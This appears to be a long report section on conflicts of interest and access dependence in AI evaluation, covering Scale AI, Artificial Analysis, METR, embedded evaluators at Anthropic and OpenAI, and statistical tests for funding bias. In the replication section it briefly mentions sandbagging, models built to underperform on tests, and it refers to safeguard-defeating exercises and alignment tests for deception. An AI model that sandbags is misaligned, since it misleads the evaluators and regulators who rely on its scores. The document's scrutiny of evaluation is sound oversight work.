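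Meta acquired 49% of Scale in June 2025 for about $14.3 billion. Gizmodo's *AI Startups and the Case of the Allegedly Missing Trade Secrets* put Scale's valuation at roughly $29 billion. The Verge's *Scale AI still exists and it’s suing an ex-employee over corporate espionage* reported that Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and other senior staff. Meta competes on Scale's leaderboards, so the deal left Scale ranking a company that owned almost half of it and employed some of its former leaders.

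Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, which limits its formal power over the business, but it still has a financial tie to the company. The departing staff are a separate problem, because anyone who had seen the private questions could have remembered them or known what kinds of tasks they contained. There is no public evidence that this happened or that Scale's rankings favored Meta. Scale could reduce the risk by replacing the questions those staff could see and publishing separate scores for the old and new sets.

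Google and OpenAI moved to reduce or end their work with Scale after the deal. They worried less about leaderboard scores than about Meta learning what data they were buying. But they knew the business well, and they were unwilling to rely on Scale's assurances that it would remain independent. A government asked to accept Scale's test results under an international agreement could reasonably be just as cautious.

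### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis compares AI models' ability, speed and price. It runs many of its tests itself instead of copying developers' scores, and publishes most of the results for free. It makes money by selling subscriptions to businesses and private benchmarking to AI companies. Some of its customers therefore appear in its rankings, although its founders say nobody can pay for a place or a better result.

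Its founders also describe a "mystery shopper policy". They open accounts that don't carry the company's name and run tests through them to check whether a provider secretly gives known testers a faster or better model than ordinary customers get. This doesn't work for a model that is not yet on sale, because only the developer can provide access.

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an overall index, and choosing how to weight them takes judgment even when every test is accurate. Suppose one model scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and another scores 70 and 72. With equal weights, the second model leads by 71 to 70. If mathematics counts for 60%, the first leads by 72 to 70.8. Both weightings are reasonable. The company publishes its method and the separate scores, so readers can recalculate the index with different weights, but most people who quote a ranking will not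 do so.

Nat Friedman, an early investor in Artificial Analysis, also paid for the FrontierMath pilot and joined Meta in 2025 to work on AI. The tie belongs in a disclosure, even though he invested before he took the job and his stake is probably too small to give him much influence. The disclosure would have to be updated when an investor changes employers. The share of revenue that comes from developers in the rankings would be more important to disclose. Artificial Analysis, Arena and SemiAnalysis could each publish that percentage without naming clients.

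## Finding dependence on AI companies that involves no payment

Some ties that could sway a measurement never appear in an organization's accounts. METR is the best case to study because it has refused AI companies' money but still relies on them for models, computing and information. It also writes about this reliance more openly than most organizations.

### METR's donors and its rule on gifts

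METR gets most of its funding from donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. Other supporters it names include the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled donor funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. METR does not list Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main donor, although it says there are "many others."

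The list gives no amounts, so an investigator can't use it to calculate how concentrated METR's funding is. Two of METR's supporters get money from early investors in Anthropic. Eric Schmidt funds Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. The office enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that METR tests. A company unhappy with a finding could object that METR works for its regulator and that METR's mission rests on the belief that people could lose control of AI. The contract and that belief would push METR toward harsher findings, while its need for access pushes it toward gentler ones, and these pressures may not cancel out.

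In 2025, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees," however junior. Its general explanation is that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy. The old rule would also look much worse today, since it could have let METR draw almost half its budget from people whose wealth depended on Anthropic's share price. As worded, the new rule doesn't cover former employees who have kept their shares.

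The ban is expensive for METR because it now turns away funding from some of the people best able to understand and pay for its work. METR's *Careers* page promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs," and METR has described recruitment as the main limit on its work.

In a short public statement on conflicts of interest, METR promises to reduce them where possible and to disclose the rest in the assessments they affect. That placement helps because someone reading an assessment of Anthropic probably won't look up a general policy page. But METR decides which conflicts remain after its precautions, and it could easily overlook one that involves its own ideas. METR prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as measured capabilities grow, and many developers have since adopted policies built on it. When METR assesses how well such a policy works, it is partly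 reviewing its own work, which accountants treat as a conflict even if no money changes hands.

### Free tokens

AI companies charge for use of their models by the token. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access and free tokens, which it calls "significant" and uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

Donated tokens that METR spends on testing the donor's own model make the test possible and have little value afterward. Tokens that METR uses for engineering replace something it would otherwise have to buy. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million, 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million, enough to matter to a nonprofit. An investigator would want to know the value of each company's tokens at list prices and how METR divided them between testing and everything else.

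Free tokens give METR no obvious reason to favor one company, since several rivals provide them. But the tokens may affect which models METR studies. A thorough test of an AI agent can take many long runs, which cost METR less when the developer provides the tokens. METR could therefore study models less if they come from companies that provide none, including some Chinese developers. Under an international agreement, this would leave better evidence about the companies that cooperated than about those that did not, even if every test was fair.

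### How access dependence works

METR could buy tokens for models already on sale, but it needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model, see internal test results, or interview the people who trained the model. The company also decides what the evaluator may examine and for how long, and often what the evaluator may publish. Later, it decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

The depth and length of an evaluator's access can each change the result. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which an evaluator can only query a model and read its output, from white-box access, which lets the evaluator inspect and modify the model's internals. Shallow access makes an evaluator more likely to miss a dangerous capability. Some evaluators get no access before release,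 while others get more than 20 business days. The British government's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Companies have real reasons for these limits. An evaluator who sees a model's detailed output probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and one who works for several developers could accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues believe that companies could largely solve these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. Until companies do so, outsiders will find it hard to tell a security precaution from an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

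An evaluator's hope of being invited back can affect its report even if the company makes no threat. Suppose an evaluator values its access at $5 million and thinks a critical passage would raise its chance of losing that access from 5% to 7%. The passage then has an expected cost of $100,000. An honest evaluator would accept that cost for a major finding, but might not for a side remark. Dependence on access is therefore likely to remove minor criticism first and leave the main conclusions alone.

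Outsiders may never learn that a company refused access. Under the confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026, staff refer to unreleased models by animal code names, and even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip. Staff may not use private information to comment on developers, and are asked to avoid sweeping judgments about them outside official publications. These rules are sensible for an organization that holds several rivals' secrets, but they also mean that outsiders can infer almost nothing from METR's silence about a company.

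### Who could approve METR's findings in 2026

For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This arrangement improved on earlier agreements, some of which had required METR to submit reports for approval.

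But each company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the release of its information. All four companies named in the report stayed to the end, and the public would not know if a fifth had withdrawn after seeing its private report. Companies could also redact or anonymize their own information, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

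METR conceded that its need for good working relationships had influenced the project. That need was the reason for the silent exit option, and it made METR slower to contest redactions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. This is close to what one would expect from the expected-cost argument. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it changed a central one. A verification body would still need the comparisons to know which party was doing worse.

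METR worked for Anthropic under two other sets of terms that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. METR's own review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

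Anthropic formally had less power over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material was confidential and might help rival developers move faster.

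Readers saw the whole review, which Anthropic could have suppressed, but much less of the evidence behind the assessment, which Anthropic could only redact. This is probably because deeper access gave METR more confidential information to report. Publication rights alone are a poor guide to how much evidence will reach the public, and a company that offers generous access may redact more than one that offers very little.

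### The promise of embedded evaluators

Both METR assessments came after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outside evaluators access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished products and how it trained its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge by AI companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

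Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine the private material and tell the public what they conclude. An evaluator on site can also follow a model through training and question the staff, which no outside test allows. This is a strong argument for embedding, because an outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell how the company decided it was safe.

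Anthropic's examples of commercially sensitive information include its computing and training data. An agreement with a compute threshold would depend on those figures. An embedded evaluator might know that a training run had crossed the threshold but be unable to publish the number.

The METR team at Anthropic has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, and gives them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it also decides what information belongs in those categories.

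Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial condition, but the operational one is hard for any embedded team to meet. Such a team works in the company's offices, uses the company's computers, and can stay only as long as the company allows.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the institutions they oversee. The comparison supports embedding as a way to learn how a firm operates, but bank examiners work for a government agency with a legal right to be there, so a bank can't end the visit because it dislikes a finding. METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, at least until laws give evaluators a right of entry. Anthropic has said it will propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

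OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On November 16, it announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, how disputes are resolved, and conversations with employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests for behavior such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access."

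Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's pilots fell far short of Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman said that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable." Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced it to act, but thought the pilots did not provide employee-level access. OpenAI had presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the stronger September promise.

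The pilots are an improvement over a few days with a finished model. Even Transluce's six-week project allows about 30 business days. But a fixed scope lets the company exclude some questions. An "employee-like" evaluator could follow an unexpected lead into another department, while an evaluator with a defined project may have to ask permission first.

### Accenture as seller and evaluator

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on September 18 that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead work on testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that embedded evaluation had no standards for access or reporting and no settled funding system.

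Accenture already had a commercial reason to want Anthropic's models to succeed. In December 2025, Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). A finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales, whoever paid for the evaluation.

Accenture has some protection that METR lacks, because its annual revenue is about $70 billion and losing Anthropic would not threaten the whole firm. That loss might well threaten the business group, though, and Faculty's managers could face pressure from colleagues who sell Claude. Anthropic defends the choice on the grounds that Accenture knows how businesses use AI. That knowledge is useful for testing safeguards, and Accenture gained much of it by selling AI systems.

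### The dispute over publishing findings

How soon an evaluator can publish is contested even when the company has no veto. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors, released in September, include time for the company to fix what assessors find before publication. Computer security researchers commonly give software makers time to fix a flaw, because publishing it sooner helps attackers. They usually set a deadline, after which they can publish even if the flaw remains. A delay makes less sense for a finding that doesn't help attackers, such as evidence that a company broke its own safety policy.

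Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that publishing evidence protects the public from weak evaluators as well as from companies. Outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one if evaluators publish only a verdict. When evaluators show their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge both, and a company gains less by choosing an agreeable evaluator. Cotra accepts that companies would need some redactions, but hopes that readers would seldom have to rely on METR's scientific judgment.

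Six weeks later, METR's assessment of Anthropic fell well short of that aim because Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. METR told readers this and listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right at OpenAI, which it calls "meta-transparency," to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Such a right keeps readers from mistaking a heavily restricted assessment for a full one, though it doesn't recover the missing evidence.

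Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, treat the dispute as part of a larger problem in which AI companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does it, who pays, and what the public learns. Independent evaluation therefore depends on the goodwill of a few firms. They warn that making embedded work the norm could reinforce a narrow view of evaluation that mainly serves developers. The paper's main contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI and would benefit from a more open market, but METR's own account of its May report also supports their basic point.

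### People who change sides

Access can also depend on personal relationships. METR's May report drew partly on an exercise, initiated by an Anthropic employee, in which an embedded tester tried to defeat the company's safeguards. Friendly contacts like this produce evidence nobody could otherwise obtain, but they also make it harder to write a harsh report.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to oversee it. The main evidence is METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies." METR also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority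 that Anthropic can't revoke.

The last of these objections is the most serious, because more staff or a new office would not solve it. The social ties are harder to assess. METR deserves credit for disclosing them, but it refers only to "some staff", so readers can't tell whether the people with close friends at Anthropic worked on the Anthropic assessment.

Careers create a related conflict. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI to launch Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces and tasks for training AI agents. Its stated goal was to automate all work. Besiroglu had apologized for Epoch AI's handling of FrontierMath three months earlier. Mechanize's backers included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Anthropic was reportedly an early customer.

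Some critics objected to the goal itself. Others, especially in the AI safety circles that had supported Epoch AI, complained that a nonprofit they valued for informing the public had turned out to be training people to speed up AI development. The second complaint bears on measurement. Any company could have used much of Epoch AI's research, which was public, but the founders also took with them experience in designing hard tests, which are close to what Mechanize sells.

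A month before the launch, the three had published an economic model with other Epoch AI researchers. It implied that automating work could justify far more investment in AI than companies were making. There is no evidence that their plans influenced the model, and readers could change its assumptions. But anyone about to start an automation company has an interest in that conclusion, and readers could not have known about the company yet. Readers often can't see this kind of conflict until after publication, when the researcher's next job is announced.

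People also move in the other direction. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI, and Cotra had made AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and its work on preparing for very advanced AI, and now runs AVERI, which promotes audits of AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). People move between government evaluators and AI companies too. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute when it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and joined Anthropic the following year.

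Former employees may be tougher on a company than strangers would be, because they know where to look and some left over disagreements about safety. People who hope to be hired by the company have a more worrying incentive. A waiting period before an assessor can take a job there would reduce that incentive, although few evaluators could afford a long one without pay. OpenAI's published protocols for its embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods." Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes Apollo's conflict policy and argues that AI evaluation should be modeled on larger, well-established industries.

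### Whether the expertise exists elsewhere

Evaluators usually reply that most people who can do this work are employed by AI companies or have close ties to them. METR has argued that companies' safety claims increasingly depend on the details of how they trained a model, so it needs researchers who might otherwise work at those companies. A rule against hiring anyone with industry ties would leave it with staff who could not spot a misleading claim.

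Testing unreleased models does largely require experience from inside AI companies, because the methods are new and companies keep many of them private. An inexperienced evaluator might also be easier to mislead than a conflicted one. This need for experience justifies hiring former employees, but it is a much weaker reason for sharing an office with current ones or letting an evaluator assess a close friend's work.

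Dependence on the companies for expertise is also weaker in other kinds of measurement. Checking a data center's power supply takes an electrical engineer, and reading a company's accounts takes an accountant, but neither needs to have trained an AI model. Even for model testing, Anthropic has engaged SecureBio, whose main expertise is in biological threats. Cotra expects scientists outside the companies to weigh safety against speed differently, because they gain less from fast progress. These scientists can contribute only if evaluators publish enough evidence, so redactions help keep the expertise among people close to the companies.

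### What an organization could do without cooperation

An investigator can gauge access dependence by asking which work would continue if every AI company stopped cooperating tomorrow.

| Work | What it needs from the company | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping data centers from satellite images, permits and filings | Nothing | It continues |
| Testing a model with downloadable weights | Nothing after release | It continues, at the tester's expense |
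| Testing a model sold online | An account | It continues unless the company blocks the tester |
| Testing a model before release | Early access | It stops |
| Examining training or internal monitoring | Staff, documents and internal systems | It stops |

Epoch AI's list of data centers would continue. Much of METR's work on time horizons would too, but only on models already released and at full price. METR's assessments of internal AI agents would end, and no other work in the table could reveal a danger before a model reached the public.

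A tracker that needs no company's consent may still need a government's. In March 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been supplying. A tracker that bought images from American firms could also lose access if the US government objected to what the tracker was counting. It could buy from European or Asian suppliers instead, whereas an evaluator denied access to an unreleased model cannot get it elsewhere.

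## Testing whether a conflict changed a result

To learn whether a conflict of interest changed a measurement, an investigator would need to know what the same people would have reported without the tie, and nobody can observe that. The next best thing is to compare the suspect result with something the tie could not have affected. There are five main ways to do this, listed here from strongest to weakest:

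| Test | What the investigator compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | The result with one from a measurer that has no such tie | Both must use the same model, settings and data |
| Holdout comparison | Scores on questions the developer could see and questions it could not | Small sets miss all but large effects |
| Clients and non-clients | An organization's results for companies that pay it and companies that don't | Client lists are rarely public |
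| Track record | Past estimates with facts disclosed later | The facts may never come out |
| Search for unpublished results | Work commissioned with work published | A missing result has many possible explanations |

The order reflects how much each test holds constant. In a good replication only the measurer changes.

### Repeating the measurement

Repeating a test of an AI model is affordable if the model is already on sale. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best run on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, cost about $19,000. By comparison, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million.

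That test also shows how easily a replication can mislead. ARC Prize ran Astra with two scaffolds. With one, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7%. The other preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps, and the best score was 99.9%. At the low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. If OpenAI had published the high score and ARC Prize the low one, many people would have suspected OpenAI of cheating, but ARC Prize produced both. A second team should therefore reproduce a score under the original settings before changing anything.

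Few published comparisons of developers' scores with independent ones are that careful. Sarma and colleagues cite evidence that outside tests often give lower scores, but several causes contribute to the gap, as they did with o3's FrontierMath scores. *Made in Hungary* (2026) describes two more cases involving HuLU, a Hungarian language benchmark. The developers of a model called Racka tested it on HuLU's public validation questions instead of the held-out set that the official leaderboard uses, and disclosed this choice only in a table caption. The developers of ChatPULI trained it on 7,344 HuLU prompts and openly attributed some of its improvement to that training. These choices make both models' scores incomparable with the leaderboard's, and can occur without an outside funder.

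Independent checks are also scarce. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, so a rival's score might have come from a different test procedure. A copied score can also be mistaken for a replication. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 50.0% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, which matches Epoch AI's own figure. The match is a successful replication if OpenAI ran the test itself, but OpenAI may have reprinted Epoch AI's number.

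Corrections to published results can also show bias, since honest ones should go both ways over time. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web) reports that OpenAI revised five published metrics after it launched Astra. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the changes improved Astra's numbers while making those of Anthropic's models worse. Knowing that some changes helped OpenAI is not enough to judge whether the corrections were biased. A full tally would be informative, because if each correction were equally likely to help or hurt OpenAI, all five would help it about 3% of the time.

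None of this evidence isolates the effect of funding. Two teams with different funders would have to test the same models on the same questions with the same settings, enough times to average out chance.

Even a perfect replication cannot reveal a problem built into the model. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critiques, European Commission researchers Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note that developers can program a model to underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. Such a model would score too low regardless of who ran or funded the test.

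### What a holdout set can detect

When a developer has seen part of a benchmark, an outsider can check whether the developer's model scores higher on that part than on the rest. But scores on two sets of questions will differ somewhat by chance.

Suppose a benchmark has 250 exposed problems and 50 held-out ones, and the model's true score on both is 25%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two scores typically varies by chance, is

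SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/n<sub>1</sub> + 1/n<sub>2</sub>)] = √[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)] ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 13 points. But a true advantage of 13 points would pass that test only about half the time, because luck would push the observed gap below the line as often as above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage (80% power), it has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 19 points. Leaked answers could raise a model's score from 25% to 35%, and this test would usually miss it.

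Smaller advantages require far more problems. With two sets of equal size and the same 25% score, the approximate requirements for 80% power are:

| Advantage to detect | Problems needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 74 |
| 10 points | 294 |
| 5 points | 1,176 |

The revised FrontierMath has 338 problems. Writing more held-out problems would help only up to a point, because the exposed set is also a sample. With 250 exposed problems, even an unlimited holdout set could not reliably detect an advantage smaller than about 8 points.

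The calculation also assumes that the two sets are equally hard. Easier held-out problems can hide a leak, and harder ones will make an honest developer look guilty. FrontierMath's Tier 4 may well have had easier held-out problems. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't, the opposite of the pattern that leaked answers should produce. If the sets were equally hard and access made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

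Faulty problems could also have caused the gap. Epoch AI later found errors in Tier 4, and if more of them were in the exposed problems, they would have lowered OpenAI's score there. Either way, the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from access, because the difference in difficulty could have hidden it.

Assigning problems to the sets at random makes them equally hard on average, but with only 20 held-out problems the draw can easily be uneven. A better remedy is to run a rival's model on the same two sets. Google, for example, had no access to FrontierMath, so any gap in its model's scores would reflect difficulty or luck. An investigator could subtract Google's gap from OpenAI's:

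effect of access = (OpenAI exposed − OpenAI held-out) − (Google exposed − Google held-out)

This subtraction can also make the test more sensitive if the two models tend to solve the same problems. In the example with 250 and 50 problems, a correlation of 0.8 between the models' results would reduce the advantage that the test could detect with 80% power from 19 points to about 12. With a correlation below 0.5, the subtraction would add more noise than it removed.

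A finding of "no significant difference" is weak reassurance when the question sets are small. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand the rules for compatible software versions, included questions written by AI models from several companies. It checked whether models did better on questions from their own company's models. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on the 60 questions from OpenAI's models than on 120 from other companies' models, but the gap was not significant (p ≈ 0.10). With sets of that size, a real 10-point advantage would reach significance less than 40% of the time. The only significant gap was for Gemini, which did worse on questions from its own company's models.

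### Clients and non-clients

Companies that pay a measurement organization may differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison of their results can be badly wrong. A study of credit ratings shows how badly. In 2010, India's securities regulator began requiring rating agencies to disclose which bond issuers also bought other services from them, such as consulting. Baghai and Becker (2015), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to compare ratings. Companies that bought the extra services had ratings about three notches better than others in the same industry. (A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+.)

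Many companies had ratings from several agencies, which allowed a fairer comparison. In simplified form, Baghai and Becker estimated

rating = α × client + company-year effect + agency effect + error

where "client" is 1 if the company bought other services from that agency in that year and 0 if it did not. The company-year effect removes everything about the company that all the agencies could see, and the agency effect removes any agency's general leniency. What remains is α, the improvement associated with being a client. It was about 0.3 notches, a tenth of the simple difference. The more a client paid for other services, the larger the improvement.

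The better ratings could still have been deserved, if an agency had learned through consulting work about strengths that its competitors missed. Baghai and Becker therefore compared default rates among companies with the same rating. Those that bought other services were about one percentage point more likely to default within a year, compared with an average default rate of 3.8%. Clients were riskier than their ratings implied, which is hard to explain without favoritism.

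A higher rating alone would have been much weaker evidence. Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) found that its ratings then rose by about 20% of a rating category relative to Moody's ratings of the same bonds, and attributed the rise to the conflict of interest. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) disputes that explanation, because agencies paid by issuers also became relatively better at predicting defaults. Both papers could be right, since an agency with more money might become more accurate overall and still favor its best customers.

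Investors can test the effect of ownership in a similar way. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's was more generous than Standard & Poor's to companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had important investments. Investors could make the same comparison for SemiAnalysis' ClusterMAX ratings of firms its founder has invested in, if a second organization rated those firms by similar criteria.

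For AI leaderboards, an investigator could check whether Arena and Artificial Analysis each rank their own clients higher than the other does. The two measure different things, which would make the comparison harder to interpret, but the bigger obstacle is finding out who the clients are. Baghai and Becker could do their study only because a regulator had forced the agencies to disclose their clients.

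### Checking old estimates

India's bond defaults were public, so anyone could eventually see which ratings had been too generous. People can sometimes check trackers' estimates of chips and training compute similarly, against company accounts, court filings or a developer's later disclosures.

The direction of a tracker's errors is more revealing than their size. If the tracker were equally likely to guess too high or too low, at least 15 of 20 estimates would err in the same direction only about 4% of the time. But a lopsided record can have causes other than funding, since one mistaken assumption about utilization would push every compute estimate the same way. To suggest a funder's influence, the errors would have to match the funder's interests, for instance if estimates were too low for companies that pay the tracker and too high for their rivals.

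Sarma and colleagues recommend systematically comparing influential AI forecasts with outcomes, but note that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge how well calibrated its forecasters are. Checking estimates would be even harder under an international agreement, because a state that successfully hid its chips would never reveal how many it had.

### Missing results and the evidence from medicine

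Extensive medical research on sponsorship suggests that unpublished work can matter more than any flaw in published work. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined evidence from 75 papers on drug and device studies. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies had favorable results, about 64% of the industry-funded ones would. Industry-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other studies.

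Standard quality checks did not explain the difference, and an investigator who checked only the methods would have found little wrong. The industry-funded studies were about as good as the others at randomly assigning patients and following them up, and somewhat better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment).

Drug companies may also fund better drugs. Oostrom accounted for this by comparing trials that tested the same pair of antidepressants or antipsychotics but had different sponsors. The manufacturer of Effexor funded 14 trials of it against Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It came out ahead in one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its own manufacturer was involved, which is 49% of the average difference in effectiveness that the trials reported.

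Most of this effect probably came from trials that were never published. Adding the unpublished trials that Oostrom could find reduced the effect by 20%. Trial registrations suggest that three more trials went unseen for every one in the data. If so, including them would reduce the effect by about 90%. These estimates are rough, but they help explain why quality checks find so little, because a checker who examines one study at a time can't see that another is missing. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients.

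Sponsorship is still associated with favorable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. But these trials tested different products, so the gap may partly reflect which products companies chose to fund alone.

An investigator looking for missing AI results could start by comparing lists of commissioned work with what was published. Epoch AI, for example, names most of its paid engagements. Many of these were private consultations that nobody meant to publish, so a missing publication is little more than a reason to ask Epoch AI and the client what happened.

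### How far these findings apply to AI

The medical evidence applies best to the scores that AI developers publish for their own models. An AI developer has much the same incentive as a drug company testing its own product, and it can repeat a test far more cheaply. Selective publication could therefore be a bigger problem in AI than in medicine.

Credit ratings are a closer parallel to Arena or ClusterMAX, where a company may pay for one service and be ranked by the same organization. Charging the users of the ratings instead doesn't necessarily remove the conflict. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found signs that raters lean toward the positions their investor clients hold, which is relevant to any chip analyst who sells to hedge funds.

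Neither field offers a good parallel for a foundation's grant to a tracker, because the foundation sells no product that the tracker measures. The payers in these studies also mostly wanted favorable results, whereas a developer near a legal threshold might want a low score. Marking down an AI company's score by 27%, or an AI ranking by some equivalent of 0.3 notches, would be a mistake. The studies are more useful as a reason to check unpublished runs and side contracts.

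### Choosing the questions

A funder can also shape the evidence without changing any answer, by deciding which questions to pay for. All five tests can miss this.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, whose organizers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. A new model of equal ability would look better than those five, because the organizers had not removed the questions it could answer. The paper also describes an extreme case in which two models each solve half of all tasks, but the test contains only tasks that model A solves and model B fails. Model A would score 100% and model B zero. An independent team would get the same scores, a holdout set drawn at random from those tasks would show no gap, and nothing would be missing from the published results.

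Oostrom found selection of this kind in medicine, where companies tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors. The 49% figure excludes that advantage because it comes from comparing only identical pairs of drugs. This is the best method for testing whether funding changed a result, but by design it does not test whether funding influenced which questions were studied.

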